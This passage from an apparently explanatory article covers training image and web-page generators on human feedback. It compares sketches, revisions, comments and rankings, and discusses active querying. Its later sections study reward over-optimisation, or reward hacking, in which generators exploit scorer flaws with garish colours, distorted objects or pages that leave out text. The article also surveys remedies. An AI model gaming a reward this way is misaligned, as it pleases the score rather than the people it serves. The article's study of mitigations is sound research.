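| Comments | 152 | 87 seconds | 57.3% |
| Sketches | 181 | 73 seconds | 63.6% |
| Revisions | 64 | 3 minutes 27 seconds | 76.1% |

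Sketches probably beat comments because they were more specific. A typical sketch showed where to make text larger, while a typical comment was that the page had a poor information hierarchy, which is harder for a language model to act on.

A small number of consistent labels can be worth more than a large number of noisy ones. If 76% of people prefer one page to another, about 14 votes are enough to tell this apart from an even split with 95% confidence. If 57% prefer it, the number is closer to 200. The information in a set of labels therefore grows roughly with:

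n · (2p − 1)²

Here n is the number of labels and p is the chance that each is right. If we treat the team's choices as correct, the revisions score 17, the sketches 13, the comments 3 and the rankings 0.3. These scores are very rough because the team gave 695 ratings in total. If the ratings were spread evenly, each agreement rate would have a margin of error of about seven points. If the true agreement rate for rankings were 56%, they would score 15, because their speed would make up for the noise.

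To train a generator, the researchers first fitted a separate reward model to each kind of feedback by adjusting only the last layer of UIClip, which had already been trained to assess design using deliberately damaged pages. The generator then made about 400,000 pages from 11,600 descriptions. For each description, the researchers paired the page the reward model scored highest, as the winner, with a randomly chosen page, as the loser, and used ORPO to train the generator on these pairs. For sketches, the generator made more than 2,000 pages for every page a designer had marked up.

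The same six team members judged the results in 405 blind comparisons. The generators trained on sketches and on revisions both beat the original, and the one trained on sketches did best. Training with UIClip and no designer feedback also helped. Training on comments or rankings made no difference or made the pages slightly worse. The reward model trained on 181 sketches also improved two other generators, and the team preferred the better one's pages to GPT-5's.

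The agreement rates are weak evidence against ranking. A revision fixes some of a page's flaws, so most people should be able to tell which version is better. The ranked pages had no such built-in difference, and UIClip had already removed the weakest 24 of every 32, so the designers had to rank pages of similar quality. When the team members checked the revisions, they were also ranking pairs of pages, and they chose the designer's version 76% of the time, which suggests that ranking worked reasonably well on pairs with a clear difference.

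Using the same judges twice creates another problem. If revisions and sketches matched the team's taste better than rankings did, a generator trained on them would produce pages the team liked. Training on the designers' rankings might have produced pages that designers liked, but no outside designers judged the final pages. The study also had no version in which the language model improved the pages without advice, so some of the benefit credited to designers' sketches could have come from the rewriting.

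Even so, a reward model that has already learned the basics seems able to learn from a few hours of expert time. All the sketching took less than four hours. Collecting Arena's 5.6 million votes at the designers' ranking speed would take about 19,000 hours.

### Descriptions instead of choices

A person could also describe what they like. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared written profiles of people's preferences with records of their interactions with items, such as what they had viewed. For new users, text gave much better predictions than collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories liked. Text remained competitive as the histories grew, and combining text with histories worked best.

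Beating collaborative filtering for new users is easy, because they have almost no history to compare. It's more impressive that the text profiles kept up with it later. Cruz and colleagues also found that a compact table of features, extracted from the profiles by a language model, kept most of their predictive value. This fits the idea that taste, or at least the part people can put into words, depends on fairly few features.

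*Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) already combined written descriptions of people's tastes with examples. Participants wrote short paragraphs about the films they liked and disliked, then named five examples of each.

Written descriptions seem less useful when people judge AI outputs. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested whether people's accounts of themselves, or of what they wanted from AI, helped predict which answers they would reward. Neither clearly improved the predictions. In the interface study by Peng and colleagues, designs picked from eight choices also did better than designs based on a written description. One reason may be that people know which film directors they like but not why one layout feels calmer than another.

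A compromise is to ask people for a choice and the reason for it. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives the example of someone gathering mushrooms who says they prefer one for its colour and shape. They probably don't care about its weight. With an ordinary comparison, any of the three features could explain the choice, so the learner would need more comparisons to rule out weight. Asking for reasons saves judgements only if people know why they chose as they did.

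### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Developers can also get more from each judgement by choosing the pairs carefully, which is called active querying. Choosing pairs whose outcome the model can't predict works badly for taste. The model may fail to predict the outcome because it hasn't learned enough or because people are evenly split, and another judgement will help much only in the first case.

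Bayesian methods separate the two by keeping several possible accounts of people's taste and asking where they disagree. The expected information from a question is:

H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. Suppose the jazz club's audience likes either bold posters or quiet ones, and the developer considers both equally likely. When a bold poster is compared with a quiet one, the bold one has a 90% chance of winning under the first account and a 10% chance under the second. The average is 50%, and an answer gives 0.53 bits of information. When two equally bold posters are compared, the average is also 50%, but an answer gives no information because the chance is 50% under both accounts.

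*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) combines this approach with a language model, because in many real tasks even listing the features to ask about is hard. The gains for visual taste have been small so far. The eight questions that Peng and colleagues chose in a similar way improved their predictions by less than one percentage point.

A better starting guess can also reduce the number of questions needed. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) use a language model to estimate a new user's trade-offs, such as how much they would pay to save an hour, before the user makes any choices. On seven sets of choices, this improved the first predictions by 5 to 40 percentage points over starting with no information. The estimates helped about as much as surveying 6 to 40 people, so the benefit is greatest for a product's first few users. The method may help less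 with a taste in typography, which is harder to state as numbers than a trade-off between time and money.

Shi and colleagues analyse PILAF, another way to choose pairs for online DPO. It draws some pairs from the current policy. For the others, it takes one output from a version of the policy that has moved further from the reference model and one from a version that has moved back towards it. After the single training step on the club's posters, with β at 1, the first version would make A, B and C with probabilities of 0.26, 0.38 and 0.36, and the second would be the reference model itself. People's choices between the two outputs then show whether the policy is moving in the right direction. Shi and colleagues prove that PILAF's pairs make online DPO's updates approximate direct improvement of the shared objective, most closely when the policy already fits people's preferences well. They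 don't estimate how many judgements this would save.

The two outputs in a pair have to differ enough for people to see the difference. In most of the handwriting pairs, the outputs were too alike to use. After UIClip's filter had discarded some pages, the research team agreed with Apple's designers on the remaining pairs no more often than chance. Kuwata and colleagues suggest generating more varied pairs, including some that pair a success with an obvious failure. Apple's researchers did something similar without using more of the designers' time, by adding pairs that included the discarded pages and letting UIClip label them.

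## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard against the score?

A reward model can be right about nearly every output and still be a poor target for training, because training searches for the outputs that score highest, and some outputs score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. At first, the learned score and people's opinion of the outputs rise together, but with enough training the score keeps rising while people's opinion levels off or falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking, and it affects direct preference optimisation as well as two-stage training.

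### Why a nearly perfect score can fail

Some errors only slow progress. Suppose the jazz club's reward model adds random noise to each poster's true score, and both have bell-shaped distributions centred on zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average true score of a poster with a particular learned score:

average true score = learned score × Var(true) / ( Var(true) + Var(noise) )

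If the noise varies as much as the true scores do, posters with a learned score of 3 have an average true score of 1.5. Noise of this kind can't make quality fall, so choosing higher-scoring posters still improves quality, but only half as much as the learned score rises.

Rare but large errors can. Suppose the reward model is exactly right about ordinary posters, whose true scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. But one poster in 1,000 has garish colours, which the model scores at 5 and people would score at −3. The club generates a batch of posters and prints the one with the highest learned score:

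| Posters in the batch | Chance of printing a garish one | Average learned score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −0.7 |

This reward model ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the fault. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 posters works well, but picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 is worse than choosing one at random. Reinforcement learning searches in a similar way, and once it finds the garish posters, it also makes the model produce them more often.

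### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues measured the effect with language models. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled pairs of outputs, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then optimised against the smaller models with PPO or best-of-N sampling, and used the large model to score the results. They described the true score R by the distance d from the starting policy, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

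Best-of-N sampling: R = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

The number α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly errors offset it. With best-of-N sampling, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

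Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but showing a reward model the same ones four times didn't. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its true score peaked at almost the same distance.

DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward also comes from a limited set of choices and can be wrong about other outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for DPO and similar methods. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted win rates judged by GPT-4 well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length in the loss didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

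More recent work explains how far a given number of comparisons can take a policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove this limit in a simplified setting:

gain in true score ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible outputs that would suit a given prompt. The limit has two parts, one set by the KL divergence and the other by the number of comparisons. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't gain much, however good its information is. M comparisons cover at most 2M outputs, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of the judged outputs that suit the prompt. The best of a random sample improves very slowly as the sample grows.

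Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. If pM rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the upper limit on the gain rises by about 14%, consistent with the small benefit Arena got from its last few million votes. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, formulas of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

All three studies used a model in place of human judges, so they are better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the point at which people would start to object. The proof by Aouad and colleagues assumes that whoever chooses the pairs to compare doesn't know how good the outputs are, so it doesn't cover a developer who keeps collecting judgements of the policy's latest outputs.

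### Vivid colours and distorted objects

Over-optimisation is often easy to see in images. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the image generator Janus-Pro on different rewards. One was HPS, which was trained on people's preferences, another was an object detector, and a third was a model that checks whether an image matches its prompt. They also trained a copy on HPS and the detector together.

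HPS produced vivid backgrounds and unnaturally strong colours. The detector and the prompt checker produced plain scenes with the requested object in the middle. Every reward also produced distorted objects, including bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the detector made training steadier, but the images were still over-saturated and distorted.

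To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one flawed image and one without visible flaws, and scored them with existing models:

| Scorer | Flawed image scored higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 118 | 0 |
| HPS | 94 | 0 |
| ImageReward | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 24 | 92 |
| Object detector | 13 | 143 |

HPS did about as well as chance, and the LAION predictor scored the flawed image higher more than half the time. A picture can be attractive despite an extra finger, so the LAION scores may still be accurate as ratings of attractiveness. But training a generator on such a score doesn't reward it for drawing fingers correctly.

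The fix needed only about 200 example images and no new network. The researchers asked an existing vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic flaws, then had a language model repeatedly rewrite the question, using the examples the vision-language model misjudged with the current wording. They used the probability of the answer "no" as an extra reward, called ArtifactReward. It scored the unflawed image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, compared with 133 for ImageReward, the best existing scorer.

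GPT-4o then rated images from the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro:

| Reward used in training | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Training on HPS alone made the images more attractive but less realistic than the untrained model's. With ArtifactReward, the images were more realistic than the untrained model's but lost most of the aesthetic gain. Some of that gain presumably came from the exaggerated colours, so losing it may not have made the images worse. With the smaller version of Janus-Pro, realism improved even under HPS alone, but much more with ArtifactReward. People didn't judge the final images.

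### When tiny differences drive training

A second cause of over-optimisation lies in GRPO's arithmetic, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, point out that image scorers often give nearly the same score to every image in a group, so the division magnifies very small gaps. Suppose three posters score 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303:

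| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 5, 10 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

Razin and colleagues found that small gaps in score make ordinary policy-gradient training slow. Dividing by the standard deviation restores the speed, but the policy then learns as much from a gap of 0.002 as from a gap of 10. The smaller gap may be noise, or it may reflect a slight bias towards bright colours, which training then reinforces thousands of times.

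When Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, using HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but at around step 160 the images collapsed into extreme colours. With UnifiedReward as the reward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

Their method, Pref-GRPO, has a judge compare every pair of images in a group and rewards each image with the share of its comparisons that it wins. This doesn't remove the magnification, because three posters with win rates of 0, 0.5 and 1 also get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A more plausible benefit is that win rates limit the reward for an extreme score. If the learned scores were 0.301, 0.302 and 0.400, ordinary GRPO would give advantages of −0.72, −0.70 and 1.41, so the policy would learn mainly to copy whatever had produced the 0.400. With win rates, the advantages would still be −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

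Wang and colleagues also converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates, keeping the same scorer. The images darkened much less, but the result on a test of how well images follow their prompts rose only from 63.6 to 64.3, compared with 69.5 for the full method with the pairwise judge. Using win rates therefore seems to have helped with stability, while the better judge probably accounted for most of the improvement in the test score. The comparisons increased scoring time per training step from 3 to 7 seconds for groups of eight images, and from 5 to 22 seconds for groups of 16.

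### How Arena combined its rewards

Ban and colleagues at Arena have described the most complete attempt so far to prevent over-optimisation in an image generator. They began with the reward model trained on 5.6 million votes and added safeguards as problems appeared. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each version with the original FLUX.2 [dev]:

| Reward | Win rate over the original |
|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% |
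| Faithfulness only | 36.6% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% |
| The same, plus constraints on every prompt | 60.5% |
| The same, plus constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2% |
| The same, plus a bonus for avoiding known faults | 52.6% |
| The same, but with a veto instead of the bonus | 63.5% |
| Average of the strict-prompt and veto models | 66.0% |

When the generator was trained on the preference reward alone, its images stayed attractive but followed their prompts less and less closely. It added generic decoration and left out things the prompts asked for.

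The faithfulness reward checks whether anything the prompt asked for is missing from the image. A language model turns each prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average. A vision-language model answers them, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers. Images lost detail when the generator was trained on this reward alone. Adding the preference reward led the generator to include extra objects that made the requested ones easier to recognise. For example, one prompt asked for toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator also put a solid toy horse on the table.

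Ban and colleagues therefore added a constraint reward, which checks for details that the prompt didn't request. Such details are sometimes welcome. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may be glad of some flowers, but someone who asks for a spaceship with no background doesn't want one added. When the constraints applied to every prompt, the generator removed harmless details too, and one background became plain white. The researchers then had a language model sort the prompts by how much freedom they left, and applied the constraints only to the strict ones, about a third of the total. The language model agreed with human labels of which prompts were strict 89.5% of the time.

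Problems remained even with all three rewards. The researchers examined 205 failures and found two recurring faults. The generator added garbled text, such as meaningless writing on a napkin, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. The researchers wrote a detector for each fault. The text detector uses a single image, while the photorealism detector compares the image with one that the original model made from the same prompt.

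A bonus for passing these checks gave the generator another target to exploit, and the win rate fell to 52.6%. The veto instead changes the preference reward z:

safe preference reward = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here v is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. If a poster contains garbled text, the veto reduces a preference reward of 2 to 0 but leaves a reward of −1 as it is. A poster without faults keeps its reward unchanged.

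The veto was much better than the bonus, but it didn't raise the overall win rate above that of the model trained without detectors. It shifted the model's wins towards clean text and following the prompt. The two models also failed on mostly different prompts. The first clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the second on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Averaging the weight changes from the two models' training gave the best result. Its 1.8-point lead over the strict-prompt model is within the margin of error, though averaging also led with a second judge and with PickScore as the preference reward.

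Human votes support the recipe as a whole. In blind comparisons on Arena's website, the original model had a rating of 1,133, the strict-prompt model 1,190 and the averaged model 1,202. The total gain of 69 points means the averaged model would be expected to win about 60% of contests with the original. The margins of error are about 14 points for the original and 13 for the averaged model, so the overall improvement is clear, but the averaged model's 12-point lead over the strict-prompt model could be chance.

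Arena also tried the recipe on Ideogram 4, a generator that is good at rendering text. Training tended to spoil its lettering, so the researchers added a reward for correct text to every run. With only the text and preference rewards, the win rate was 26.6%. Adding the faithfulness and constraint rewards raised it to 55.3%. Both sets of results come from single training runs.

### Rules and judges for page design

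A page made of code gives developers more to check, because a program can measure where the browser puts each element. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CommerceVibe*, used this to train a language model with 9 billion parameters to write web code for product advertisements. The model first imitated about 28,600 examples. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on one of three kinds of feedback:

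- Rules, which check the finished page for text that is too small or overlaps, products that are missing or hidden, and elements outside the page.
- A judge, which looks at a screenshot and rates six qualities, including visual appeal and suitability for commercial use.
- Both, with equal weight.

Five designers who work in online retail scored the results out of 100 without knowing which model had made them:

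| Training | All pages | Pages with one product image | Pages with several | Judge's average score (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 81.6 | 82.1 | 78.2 | 39.3 |
| Judge | 84.4 | 85.7 | 75.5 | 41.9 |
| Rules | 87.3 | 87.9 | 83.0 | 43.4 |
| Both | 90.0 | 90.4 | 87.3 | 44.8 |

Training on the rules helped more than training on the judge, even though design is largely a matter of taste. It even raised the judge's average score by more. Perhaps the rules gave a clearer signal, since measurements of a page are more precise than ratings from 1 to 5. Fixing faults such as overlapping text also makes a page look better, so it helps on both the rules and the judge's score.

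The designers' scores show over-optimisation on pages with several product images. Training on the judge alone raised the judge's score for these pages from 40.0 to 41.0, while the designers' score fell from 78.2 to 75.5. The size of the fall is uncertain because there were only 160 such pages. Training on the judge's feedback and the rules together led to a much higher designers' score than training on either alone.

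A model can exploit rules too. The easiest way to avoid unreadable text is to write none, so Xu and colleagues added a penalty for pages that left out most of the text.

### Loss of variety

Training can narrow a model's range even when the score is perfect. Suppose the jazz club asks for two posters. The chance that they differ depends on how strongly the KL penalty holds the policy back:

| Policy | Chance that two posters differ |
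|---|---|
| Reference model | 62% |
| Ideal policy with β at 1 | 60% |
| Ideal policy with β at 0.5 | 33% |
| Best policy with no penalty | 0% |

Some of this loss is welcome, because the posters that disappear first are the ones people like least. But an ordinary reward model scores each output separately, so it gives each of 24 copies of poster C the same high score. It also learns from pooled votes, so training pushes the generator towards the majority's style for everyone.

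DPO has the same ideal policy, so it narrows the range of outputs in the same way. It can narrow that range more than intended when each pair has only one vote.

Several researchers have seen image generators lose variety. Without a KL penalty, Liu and colleagues' generator kept producing nearly the same picture. Hong and colleagues note that DRaFT's developers had also reported a loss of diversity, and in their own experiments, training against the object detector and the prompt checker made images less varied. Arena's drift towards photorealism reduced variety across prompts, because pictures that should have had different styles came to share one.

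There is less evidence on writing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds that DPO-type training can exaggerate length, especially in smaller models. But length is only one feature of style, and a model could write stories of very different lengths with the same plot. Measuring variety properly requires generating many outputs for each prompt and comparing them with one another. Win rates don't measure variety because no reader sees two stories by the same model side by side, so a model that gives every heroine the same name could still win every comparison.

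The KL penalty is the most common protection. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, it preserved variety but slightly lowered the aesthetic score. Arena's comparison with the original model's image protects one aspect of style without holding back other changes. A more direct approach is to reward a set of images together. An earlier project on diffusion models did this with a reward based on the images' overall distribution, which was meant to improve diversity and fairness. A developer could also subtract points from an output that closely resembles others in its group, though how many to subtract would itself be a matter of taste.

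### What the remedies fix and what they leave

The KL penalty keeps the policy near outputs that the reward model can score reliably, but it penalises good and bad changes alike. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping early would have done, but didn't improve the true score at any given distance from that model. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty is still useful for keeping outputs varied and coherent.

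Early stopping prevents the final collapse, provided the developer has an independent way to predict it, because the reward keeps rising. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image generator only on CLIP's measure of how well images match their prompts. After 100 steps, none of the scores had changed much. After 400, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while scores from two models of human preference had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. A second scorer can therefore give some warning, though occasional votes from people would be more reliable. Early stopping doesn't remove the cause of the collapse, and no single stopping point suits every prompt, because Ba and colleagues found that the highest achievable score differs between prompts.

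Using several rewards makes it harder for the policy to gain by exploiting one of them. This works best when the rewards make different mistakes, as the rules and the judge did in *CommerceVibe*, and less well when they miss the same flaw. For example, images from Wang and colleagues' HPSv2 run tended to be over-saturated, yet PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION predictor all scored them above the original model's. Averages can also hide conflicts between rewards. Ba and colleagues' method, which sets separate targets for each prompt, won nearly 80% of human comparisons, but only 17% of its images improved on all four scorers used.

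Rubrics catch specific faults that an overall score misses. Kao and colleagues prompted a generator trained on HPSv3 for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The picture included a person who wasn't in the prompt, but still got a high HPSv3 score. Their learned rubric penalised it for errors in detail and structure. But a rubric can cover only the faults someone has thought of, and the model that applies it can make mistakes. Arena wrote its two detectors after seeing the faults, so another round of training might produce different faults.

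Fresh human judgements deal with the cause more directly, because people see the faults the policy is currently producing. In the poster example, 1,000 comparisons of the original model's output would include only about two garish posters, too few to teach the reward model much. Once training has made half the posters garish, ten comparisons would include about ten of them. New judgements can't correct faults that people overlook, or a first impression that favours strong colours, and each round takes time and money. Hong and colleagues, Arena and *CommerceVibe* all kept their preference scorers fixed during training, so their results don't show how much of the problem regular new judgements would have solved.
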